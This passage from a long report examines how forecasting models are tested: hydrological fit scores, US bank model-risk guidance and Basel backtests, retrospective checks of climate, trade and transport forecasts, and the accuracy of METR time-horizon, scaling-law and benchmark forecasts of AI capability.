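| Five invented pairs | 0.99 | 2.07 | 0.86 | −0.71 | −0.08 |
| Average outcome every time | 0 by convention | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.41 |

Exaggerating the efficient forecast raises KGE, as it raised the concordance coefficient, but lowers NSE. An engineer who simulates many years of river flow to decide how high to build a dam needs realistic extremes, so KGE is the more suitable score. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's flood wants the error to be as small as possible, and NSE measures that error.

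The last two rows show that KGE scores can't be read like NSE scores. Always predicting the average scores 0 on NSE but −0.41 on KGE, as Wouter Knoben and colleagues pointed out in 2019. The five-pair model beats the average on KGE even though its squared error is larger than the average's.

NSE compares a model with the average flow, which is also easy to beat when a river has a strong seasonal cycle. Suppose the time of year explains 65% of the variance in monthly flow. Someone who predicts the usual flow for each calendar month, with no model of the catchment, gets an NSE of 0.65, an r² of 0.65 and no bias. These predictions meet all three of the 2015 limits for river flow (own arithmetic). A hydrologist would have to compare a model with this seasonal baseline to find out whether it predicts flow any better.

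### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks use models for many purposes, from setting loan prices to estimating losses, so a single limit on the slope would make little sense. American regulators instead describe how a bank should check its models. From 2011 the main document was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older documents withdrawn at the same time, including one on credit scoring models.

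The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts. Reviewers assess whether the model's design and assumptions are sound, compare its output with what happened, and keep monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. The comparison, called outcomes analysis, includes backtests, which score a model on past periods using only the data available at the time. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. When a model relies heavily on expert judgement, outcomes analysis also helps to test that judgement.

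"Effective challenge" means critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Without that standing, a reviewer could find a slope of 0.5 and still be unable to stop the bank from using the model.

The guidance also covers how a bank uses a model, because even an accurate model can do harm if misapplied. Before using a model for a new purpose, a bank should consider further analysis and check whether its existing controls are adequate. In urgent cases, the bank may use a model before validation is complete, but it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

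US bank regulators' guidance on model risk contains no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve notes that examiners can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 version had no such threshold and defined a model more broadly, according to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions.

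Banks do face a numerical limit on their models of trading risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, introduced it in 1996. A bank that uses its own model states a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If its losses exceed that level on five or more of 250 days, the regulator can require more capital, with the largest increase at ten or more. A bank with a correct model will have five or more such days in about 11% of years. A bank whose losses exceed the stated level on 2% of days instead of 1% will still have four or fewer in about 44% of years (own arithmetic). The graded penalty reduces the harm of penalizing a correct model, since the increase is much smaller at five days than at ten.

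### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Critics object that fixed thresholds are conventions, and the limits for river models support this view. A model with a 20% bias in monthly flow was satisfactory by the 2007 standard but unsatisfactory by the 2015 one, although rivers and their uses had not changed. Both standards drew largely on other modellers' published results, so they reflect what modellers usually achieve more than what a particular decision requires. Martyn Clark and colleagues also found in 2021 that a few days of extreme flow can largely determine a model's NSE or KGE, so a score just above a threshold may fall below it in another sample.

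EPA's intercept limits are better justified, because the agency derived them from the decision the monitors are used for. But EPA has since lowered the annual PM2.5 standard on which that decision depends, to 12 µg/m³ in 2012 and to 9 in 2024, and the limits in the eCFR of June 2026 were still based on 15.05. A monitor that just meets them can be wrong by up to 15% when the true concentration is 15, and by up to 24% when it is 9 (own arithmetic).

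A threshold can also encourage modellers to meet it in ways that make the model worse. Traffic modellers start with an estimated table of trips between zones, called a trip matrix, and software can adjust it until the modelled flows match the traffic counts. With enough adjustment, the flows will match even if the pattern of trips is wrong. TAG therefore limits how far the adjusted matrix may depart from the original. If a modeller cannot match the counts within those limits, TAG advises keeping to the limits and reporting the poorer match. TAG also warns that meeting its validation criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be fit for use.

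The main reason to fix limits in advance is that a modeller who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find one that the model meets. The developer of the five-pair model could correctly report a correlation of 0.99, no significant bias and a slope through the origin of 1.04, even though the model predicts worse than a constant. If a user had required an error-based R² above zero before seeing the results, the model would have failed despite those figures.

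This argument does not depend on the exact number, since a tolerance of 12% would prevent excuses as well as one of 10% if nobody can change it later. The critics' point still matters in choosing the number, and a limit derived from a decision, like EPA's in 2006, is easier to defend than one taken from the average published result. A modeller who misses a limit can argue openly that it is wrong for a particular use, but must then give reasons that others can check.

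### When fixed limits work

Fixed limits work best when there are many repeated cases. Chance affects even the air-monitor test, which requires at least 23 days per campaign. A monitor with no bias and a true correlation of 0.97 would fail the slope limit at one or more of the four sites about a quarter of the time. A monitor with a true slope of 1.10 would pass the slope limit about half the time at a single site, but only about one time in sixteen at all four (own arithmetic). Testing at several sites therefore protects the public from biased monitors, but it also means that manufacturers will have some good monitors rejected. With only five or ten cases, a slope limit of ±0.10 would often reject good models and accept bad ones unless the correlation was extremely high.

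The outcomes used to test a model must also be reliable. Before anyone judges a new monitor, the reference samplers must agree to within about 10%, and the rule includes a test for discarding a reading that differs too much from the other two. If the samplers disagree by more than that, the manufacturer has to fix the reference measurements before continuing. Otherwise, noise in those measurements would flatten the fitted line and could make a good monitor fail.

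The last condition is that the model and its use stay much the same after the test. An approved monitor measures the same pollutant in the same way for years, and EPA can cancel the approval if the readings no longer meet its quality objectives. A bank's customers and markets change, so a model that met a limit last year may not meet it now, which is why the guidance stresses monitoring. The regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the 2026 guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use them.

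## How have long-range forecasts in climate, trade and transport been tested?

Fixed limits need many outcomes and stable conditions, and long-range forecasters usually have neither. A climate modeller may wait thirty years for one outcome, and an economist can watch a given trade agreement take effect only once. Meanwhile, emissions, oil prices and policies change in ways the model does not cover. AI forecasters face similar difficulties, so methods from climate, trade and transport research are relevant to them.

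### Climate: wrong model or wrong inputs

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed. Each comparison ran from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came first.

A climate projection combines two estimates. One is the future change in radiative forcing, the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The other is how much the planet warms for each unit of forcing. The second depends on the physics in the model, but the first depends largely on future emissions, which climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee. If $\Delta T$ is the warming and $\Delta F$ the change in forcing, the overall error is the product of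 two ratios:

$$\frac{\Delta T_{\text{pred}}}{\Delta T_{\text{obs}}} = \frac{\Delta F_{\text{pred}}}{\Delta F_{\text{obs}}} \times \frac{(\Delta T/\Delta F)_{\text{pred}}}{(\Delta T/\Delta F)_{\text{obs}}}$$

Hausfather and colleagues tested each of 17 climate projections twice, first on warming over time and then on warming per unit of forcing. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten projections passed the first test and 14 passed the second.

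The best-known failure on the first test is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues. They described three emissions scenarios and called the middle one, B, perhaps the most plausible. The table breaks down the errors of two of these scenarios and of the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Hausfather and colleagues give the forcing ratios and the warming ratio for Scenario B. The other figures are this report's calculations, based partly on their skill scores, so they are approximate.

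| Projection | Warming, predicted/observed | Forcing, predicted/observed | Warming per unit of forcing, predicted/observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1.62 | 1.97 | 0.82 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| IPCC 1990 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 0.88 |

Scenario B predicted 54% too much warming. Slightly more than half of that error, on a logarithmic scale, came from forcing that rose too fast. The remaining 21% overestimate was small enough, given the uncertainty in the observations, to pass the second test. Part of it arises because the models give air temperatures everywhere, while the observed records use water temperatures at sea. This mismatch makes the models' trends look about 7% too high.

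Scenarios A and B came from the same model, so their values in the last column should be similar, but one is too low and the other too high. One reason is that the oceans take time to warm. If forcing rises very fast, as in Scenario A, warming lags and the ratio falls. In Scenario C, forcing stopped rising around 2000 but the delayed warming continued, so the ratio was too high and the projection failed the test. The method cleanly separates model error from input error only if the projected forcing rose at roughly the same pace as the actual forcing.

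The second test also showed that some projections were right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made them too sensitive, and also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors offset each other. On the skill scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. One of these projections, made by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, scored 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Allowing for forcing raised the number of projections that passed, but the average score across all of them was 0.69 on both tests.

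The count of 14 out of 17 overstates the evidence in two ways. All the projections were tested against the same temperature record, and five of them came from two papers by Hansen and colleagues. A projection can also pass because the data are too uncertain to reject it. For the IPCC's 2001 report, the skill score for warming per unit of forcing could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

Input error can also come from the modelling itself. McKitrick (2020), in a critique of the study, notes that a submodel turns emissions into gas concentrations and then into forcing. The emissions come from outside the climate model, but a mistake in the submodel is a modelling error that the second test would not count. A city planning its sea defences needs to know how much warming will occur, so it needs the total error, including the error in emissions.

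### Trade: models that failed on NAFTA

Economists predict the effects of trade agreements with general equilibrium models, which calculate how prices and quantities in every industry adjust to each other. In the early 1990s several such models informed the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) tested three of the most prominent. The models drastically underestimated NAFTA's effect on North American trade and missed much of how that effect differed between industries.

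Timothy Kehoe had helped build models of this kind, including one of Spain's 1986 tax reform. His lecture *Applied General Equilibrium Modeling in Spain and Mexico* (2016) compares predictions about Spain's and Mexico's reforms with what happened, using trade data for 1989 to 2009. He regressed the observed change in each industry or budget item on the predicted change. His second talk, *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, adds Horacio Sobarzo's model of Mexico.

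| Prediction | Cases | r | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, consumer prices, reform only | 9 | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Spain, consumer prices, reform and actual shocks | 9 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Spain, government revenue, reform only | 5 | 0.99 | −0.06 | 0.74 |
| Spain, government revenue, reform and actual shocks | 5 | 0.92 | −0.17 | 0.80 |
| Brown, Deardorff and Stern, Canadian exports to the US | 23 | −0.28 | 21.8 | −3.33 |
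| Brown, Deardorff and Stern, US exports to Canada | 23 | 0.39 | −26.6 | 1.34 |
| Sobarzo, Mexican imports from North America | 21 | −0.12 | 104.2 | −0.77 |

The first two rows are a conditional evaluation, like the climate one. In 1986 oil prices halved and a drought hit Spanish farming. When Kehoe and his colleagues put these shocks into the model, its price predictions went from useless to fairly accurate, although they were still too spread out. Kehoe accepts that the second set of results were no longer predictions, since they used knowledge of what had happened. A modeller who chooses which shocks to add after seeing the errors can also make a poor model look good.

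Correct inputs can make a prediction worse, as happened with government revenue. When the model included only the reform, r was 0.99, but the five items added up to a predicted rise of 1.59% of GDP, while the actual rise was 0.87%. Adding the shocks increased the predicted rise to 2.15% (own arithmetic), so the original total was closer to the actual figure partly because it left them out.

In a 2000 doctoral thesis, Alan Fox looked for outside shocks that would bring the Brown, Deardorff and Stern model's predictions for NAFTA closer to the actual outcomes, and found none. The Sobarzo model had the largest error in the size of the changes. It predicted that Mexican imports would rise by an average of 4% relative to Mexican GDP across the 21 industries, and they actually rose by 113% (our calculation, weighting each industry equally). However, much else besides NAFTA changed over those twenty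 years.

The slopes look very poor but are too uncertain to prove much on their own. If the industries are treated as independent and equally important, the 95% interval for the Sobarzo slope runs from about −3.8 to 2.3, which includes the ideal value of one, as do the intervals for the other two NAFTA slopes (own arithmetic). The models' repeated poor fit is stronger evidence against their industry predictions. For example, the Brown, Deardorff and Stern model's correlation with the data averaged zero over the six trade flows between the three countries.

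Newer models did no better. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) used a standard policy model from the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) to predict the effects of four trade agreements that began between 2004 and 2008. Across the eight trade flows, two for each agreement, the correlation between predicted and actual growth by industry from 2002 to 2015 ranged from −0.36 to 0.27 and averaged zero.

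A much simpler rule had an average correlation of 0.49 on the same eight flows. It predicts that exports will grow most in industries with a large share of products that the two countries previously traded only in small amounts. The rule came from Kehoe's earlier research on what happened after trade agreements, including NAFTA, so its success on NAFTA partly reflects hindsight. The four later agreements are a better test, although that research overlapped with them too. The correlation supports the rule's ranking of industries but not the amount of growth it predicts.

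Kehoe and colleagues also left out two trade flows as outliers. US petroleum exports to Chile had soared because of fracking, and the price of Australian beef in the United States had risen partly because of mad cow disease. These are sensible reasons, but researchers can remove by hand only the shocks they recognize.

### Testing only what the policy caused

Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, propose a way to test a policy model without having to identify every other shock. They start from the fact that an observed change has two parts. For good $i$, let $c_i$ be the true effect of the policy and $u_i$ the effect of everything else, so that $o_i = c_i + u_i$. If the model's prediction $p_i$ covers only the policy, the error is

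$$o_i - p_i = (c_i - p_i) + u_i$$

If the model is right about the policy, the first part is zero and only the other shocks remain. The next step is to find a variable $z_i$, called an instrument, that comes from the policy changes and is unrelated to the other shocks. For a correct model the instrument must then be unrelated to the errors:

$$\text{cov}(z,\, o-p) = 0$$

Adão and colleagues use this covariance as their measure of fit. It is closely related to the slope test. Rearranging the equation gives

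$$\frac{\text{cov}(z,o)}{\text{cov}(z,p)} = 1$$

provided that the instrument is related to the predictions. The left side is the slope of observed on predicted changes, estimated using only the variation that the policy caused. If the instrument is the prediction itself, this becomes the ordinary slope.

The invented cases below show why the distinction matters. In each case, the predicted effects have a standard deviation of 1. In the third, the model predicts tariff effects four times too large, but half the variance in its predictions comes from tariff cuts that the government aimed at industries already growing for other reasons (own arithmetic).

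| Case | r | Ordinary slope | Slope from policy-caused variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, small other shocks | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct model, large other shocks | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| Effects four times too large, tariff cuts aimed at growing industries | 0.74 | 1 | 0.25 |

The correlation is low for the correct model in the second row because tariffs were a small part of what happened that year, and high for the wrong model in the third because growth from other causes looks like an effect of the tariffs. The ordinary slope gives the right result in the second row but not in the third, where the error shows up only when the test uses the arbitrary part of the tariff changes. In their simulations, Adão and colleagues found that the correlation could rise as a model's average error about welfare grew. When the model was correct, the size of the other shocks did not affect how often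 their test rejected it.

A tariff on one good changes the prices of many others, so the errors for different goods are not independent and the usual standard errors do not apply. Adão and colleagues derive a test that allows for this dependence when there are many separate tariff changes.

Adão and colleagues applied the test to a model that Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues had used to predict how the 2018–19 tariffs between the United States and its trading partners affected American welfare. The test did not reject the model's predictions for import prices, export prices and tariff revenue taken together, and the estimated bias in the welfare effect was small. The test did reject the same model when the researchers gave some of its key parameters other values, which suggests that it was not too weak to detect wrong predictions.

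The result assumes that the tariff changes were unrelated to other shocks, which would not hold if the government was protecting struggling industries. The measure also adds up errors across outcomes, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. Adão and colleagues report that the test can reject the model for a subset of outcomes, but they still consider it useful for the welfare question.

Their test deliberately leaves out part of what a forecaster needs, because a model can be right about the effect of tariffs and still forecast next year's imports poorly if other causes matter more. Kehoe's simple rule, by contrast, may predict which industries will grow without showing how much of the growth a trade agreement caused.

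### Transport: optimism and selection

Transport planners have far more outcomes to learn from. In *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?* (2005), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual demand for 210 projects in 14 countries. Of these, 27 were rail projects and 183 were road projects, according to Steins's *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (2005). Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by an average of 106%. Half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20% in either direction. Both this paper and its companion, *Inaccuracy in Traffic Forecasts* (2005), report that forecasts had not become more accurate over the 30 years studied.

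Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that political causes played a larger role in rail forecasts than in road forecasts. Railway promoters have a reason to prefer high forecasts, which help get projects approved. But part of this pattern could arise even if the forecasting were unbiased, because only projects that get built have outcomes to compare with their forecasts.

Suppose the true demand for proposed railways averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and each forecast equals the true demand plus a random error that averages zero and has the same standard deviation. If the government builds only the railways with a forecast above 120, those railways have an average forecast of 137 but an average demand of 118. Their forecasts are therefore about 15% too high, although nobody exaggerated. This selection alone would make the average forecast twice the average demand only if the random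 errors were about six times as large (own arithmetic). Selection can explain a moderate excess, but is unlikely to explain most of the 106%.

This effect occurs only when the slope is below one. In the example, noise in the forecasts lowers the slope of actual on forecast demand to 0.5. If the forecasts had been efficient, choosing the projects with the highest forecasts would have caused no bias. Choosing projects by their forecasts does not change the regression line, so a planner could estimate the slope of 0.5 from the built projects and use it to correct the next forecast. The line would be misleading if the government had also used other information about demand, such as a second, unpublished forecast, to choose what to build.

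Later results for roads are better. *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, a report for the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program, drew on about 1,300 road projects in six American states and four European countries. The average gap between forecast and actual traffic was about 17%, compared with about 28% in the 1990s (McCahill, 2019, *How reliable are traffic forecasts?*). Actual traffic was generally lower than forecast, but 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane. That tolerance is relevant because engineers have to choose a whole number of lanes.

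These findings do not refute the earlier ones. NCHRP studied roads, whereas Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the largest errors for railways. Only about 130 of the NCHRP projects (10%) opened before 2003, so the figure for the 1990s is based on relatively few cases. A change in the kinds of project could also account for some of the improvement. Accuracy varied widely between places. The NCHRP report cites a study of more than 2,000 Ohio forecasts that were only slightly too high, and another of 39 Virginia projects with a median error of about 40%.

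### Turning one forecast into a range

Past errors can also show how uncertain the next forecast is. Analysts traditionally estimated this by varying a model's inputs within limits that seemed reasonable, which depends on their own assumptions. Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues (2021) instead used quantile regression on pairs of forecast and observed traffic. For each forecast, this method estimates the level that a chosen share of outcomes, $\tau$, will stay below, instead of the average outcome. It finds the intercept $a_\tau$ and slope $b_\tau$ that minimize

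$$\sum_i \rho_\tau(o_i - a_\tau - b_\tau p_i), \qquad \rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases}\tau u & \text{if } u \ge 0\\ (\tau-1)u & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

When $\tau$ is 0.05, the score penalizes an outcome below the line 19 times as heavily as one the same distance above it. The best line is therefore low enough that only about 5% of outcomes fall below it. Davis used the same score for bank losses, apart from a constant factor and a term the forecaster cannot influence (own derivation).

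Three such lines, for 5%, 50% and 95%, turn a single forecast into a median and a 90% range. In a hypothetical case where they give 0.65, 0.95 and 1.25 times the forecast, a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day becomes a median of 19,000 and a range from 13,000 to 25,000. If a wider road is worth building only above 15,000 vehicles a day, the single forecast comfortably supports building it, but the range includes traffic levels too low to justify the cost. This method improves on a straight-line correction with fixed limits of error because the range can widen as the forecast grows and need not be symmetrical.

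The range also includes errors from every source, since past errors came from wrong population forecasts and recessions as well as faults in the traffic model. Hausfather and colleagues instead removed the effect of wrong inputs, which is better for deciding whether to trust a climate model's physics. A range based on all past errors is more useful for deciding what to build.

A reliable range needs many past cases similar to the new one. About 65 of 1,291 road projects lie below the 5% line, but only one or two of 27 railways would, so a single unusual railway could move the line a long way (own arithmetic). Planners also have to keep their old forecasts, and many have not. Schmitt (2020), in *Traffic Forecasts*, quotes two researchers who called missing data probably the biggest obstacle to progress in the field. The NCHRP report therefore outlines a forecast archive alongside its quantile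 regression models.

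## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

AI forecasters have fewer outcomes to learn from than road planners do, and researchers keep replacing the tests that supply those outcomes. Most published support for AI trends is about how well a curve fits past results. Far fewer studies compare a curve's predictions with later results.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks in software engineering and related work, which took between one second and 30 hours. They gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures:

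$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the system succeeds half the time, so Kwa and colleagues call $h$ the system's 50% time horizon. METR (2026) has since stressed that the horizon is not the length of time a system can work on its own. A system with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

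They then regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date for 12 leading systems. The horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for the company's o3, released in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and R² was at least 0.96.

That R² is in-sample, and both the shared upward trend and the wide range of horizons (nearly 12 doublings) raise it. If the systems were spread evenly over that range, a fit with an R² of 0.96 would still typically miss a system's horizon by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction (own arithmetic).

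A high R² also does not show which curve is right. Kwa and colleagues note that a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, or one that later levels off, can look much like a steady exponential early on. They chose the exponential partly because 12 systems are too few to support a curve with more parameters.

### A backtest of the 207-day trend

A simple test of the trend starts from one system and projects its horizon forward. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts its horizon at 60 minutes. After $d$ days the forecast is

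$$60 \times 2^{d/207}$$

The table compares this forecast with METR's measurements of three later systems, none of which Kwa and colleagues used in their fit. The forecasts and errors are this report's own calculations.

| System | Released | Forecast (minutes) | Measured (95% interval) | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 80 | 101 (58–170) | 1.3x |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 104 | 214 (117–480) | 2.1x |
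| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150 | 320 (170–729) | 2.1x |

All three forecasts are too low, and two fall below the interval. On a logarithmic scale, forecasts and measurements correlate at 0.96, which shows little more than that both rose. The slope of measured on forecast values is 1.8, but with only three pairs its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 8, so the slope is much less certain than the direction of the error.

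The size of the error depends on the starting point. A forecaster who started from o3, which METR puts at 121 minutes, would have predicted about 254 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, only 1.3x too low (own arithmetic). But o3 was already well above the trend when Kwa and colleagues fitted it, so starting there builds in some of the later acceleration. The horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes, and starting from the very top of that interval would remove the average error. However, an underestimate of that horizon is unlikely to explain the error. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors in different systems' horizons are highly correlated, because all the systems attempt the same tasks. If the tasks made Claude 3.7 Sonnet look too weak, they probably did the same to its successors.

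METR later found a mistake in its fitting procedure. Correcting it lowered recent systems' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A 20% cut would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 256 minutes, and the forecast would still be too low by a factor of 1.7 (own arithmetic).

A forecaster could also have chosen a different growth rate. Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 143 days for systems from 2024 alone, but had little confidence in such short-run trends because they were based on so few systems. In January 2026, METR reported 89 days for systems released since 2024. The next table shows projections at each rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 (own arithmetic).

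| Doubling time | Systems used in the fit | Forecast (minutes) | Error against 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 150 | 2.1x too low |
| 143 days | 2024 | 225 | 1.4x too low |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | about 500 | 1.6x too high |

The last row's fit included Claude Opus 4.5, so the row is not a forecast, yet it is still off by a factor of 1.6. The horizon actually doubled about every 113 days between these two Claude systems.

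Small differences in the doubling time matter more in longer-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a system with a 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days would take 4.8 years to reach tasks of one working month (167 hours). It would get there 0.6 years later if the true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. If the horizon grows from that of Claude Opus 4.5, it reaches one month in September 2028 with a doubling time of 207 days and in February 2027 with one of 89 days (own arithmetic).

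### Limits of the task suite

METR's measurements have become less precise as AI systems have improved, because long tasks are expensive to build and to time. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that covered the leading systems of 2025. The larger suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of them lasting eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the best systems could do almost everything in even this suite.

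METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. Doubling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon every 207 days gives less than four hours by the end of that month (own arithmetic). Restarting the trend from Claude Opus 4.5 also gives too low a figure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and retracted their own forecasts, made about a month earlier, as much too conservative.

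Dropping systems to handle this limit introduces another error. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of leaving out any system with a horizon above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable numbers, but removing the highest values at the end of a rising series tends to make the fitted growth rate too low.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same gain in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems from which systems solved it, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though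 both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted successes on held-out data better than a straight line did.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result affects which growth rate to project. METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 systems of 2023, so a trend fitted from 2023 or 2024 includes the easy stretch. This may be one reason the 89-day doubling time overshoots for 2025, when the leading systems were already past that stretch.

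### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

A forecast that is accurate for METR's tasks can still be wrong about how useful AI will be at work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. Success rates rose at a similar pace over time on the messier and the tidier tasks, but none of the tasks scored above 8.

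The level of an AI's measured time horizon also depends on which people are timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results matched the contractors' times. An AI with a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes based on maintainers' times.

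In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that growth differs as well. He compares extrapolations of METR's curve with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research task an AI can complete. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so the gap was widening.

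METR's latest results give him some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker where success depended on judgement. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The 207-day trend thus underestimated capability on the tasks it was fitted to, while extrapolations of METR's curve can still overestimate capability in office work.

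### Scaling laws and benchmark scores

Developers also forecast from computing power instead of dates. A scaling law is a formula for how a language model's loss falls as its developers train it with more computing power $C$:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment (token) that actually came next. $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes, and forecasters estimate $A$ and $\alpha$ from smaller models. Such forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

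Benchmark scores are harder to predict, because they usually count answers as right or wrong. Suppose a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its success rate is then $p^{50}$ (own arithmetic):

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 8% |
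| 0.98 | 0.020 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 61% |

On a task that requires many correct tokens in a row, a forecaster who predicts a per-token probability of 0.98 when the true value is 0.99 can miss the success rate by 25 percentage points, even though the error in the loss is only 0.01. Early models all score near zero on such a task, so their scores help little in estimating when the steep rise will begin. Multiple-choice scores also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which a forecast of the loss does not cover.

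*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing results and found that benchmark scores followed a predictable curve on only 39% of tasks. On the others, scores were too noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also make a predictable task unpredictable. Because the failures go in different directions, no single correction would fix them. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear how often the largest developers, with better data, have the same problem.

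Forecasts that combine many models can be more accurate than this suggests. Early in 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, so the forecast was a little too high, whereas the 207-day trend was too low for the same system. When scores are close to 100%, there is little room for a forecast to be too low, especially if some of the benchmark's problems are faulty.

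### Epoch's capability index

Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish the best systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. The expected score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated all three from 1,324 scores of 179 systems. Release dates play no part in the estimates, so the steady rise in capability over time is not built into the method.

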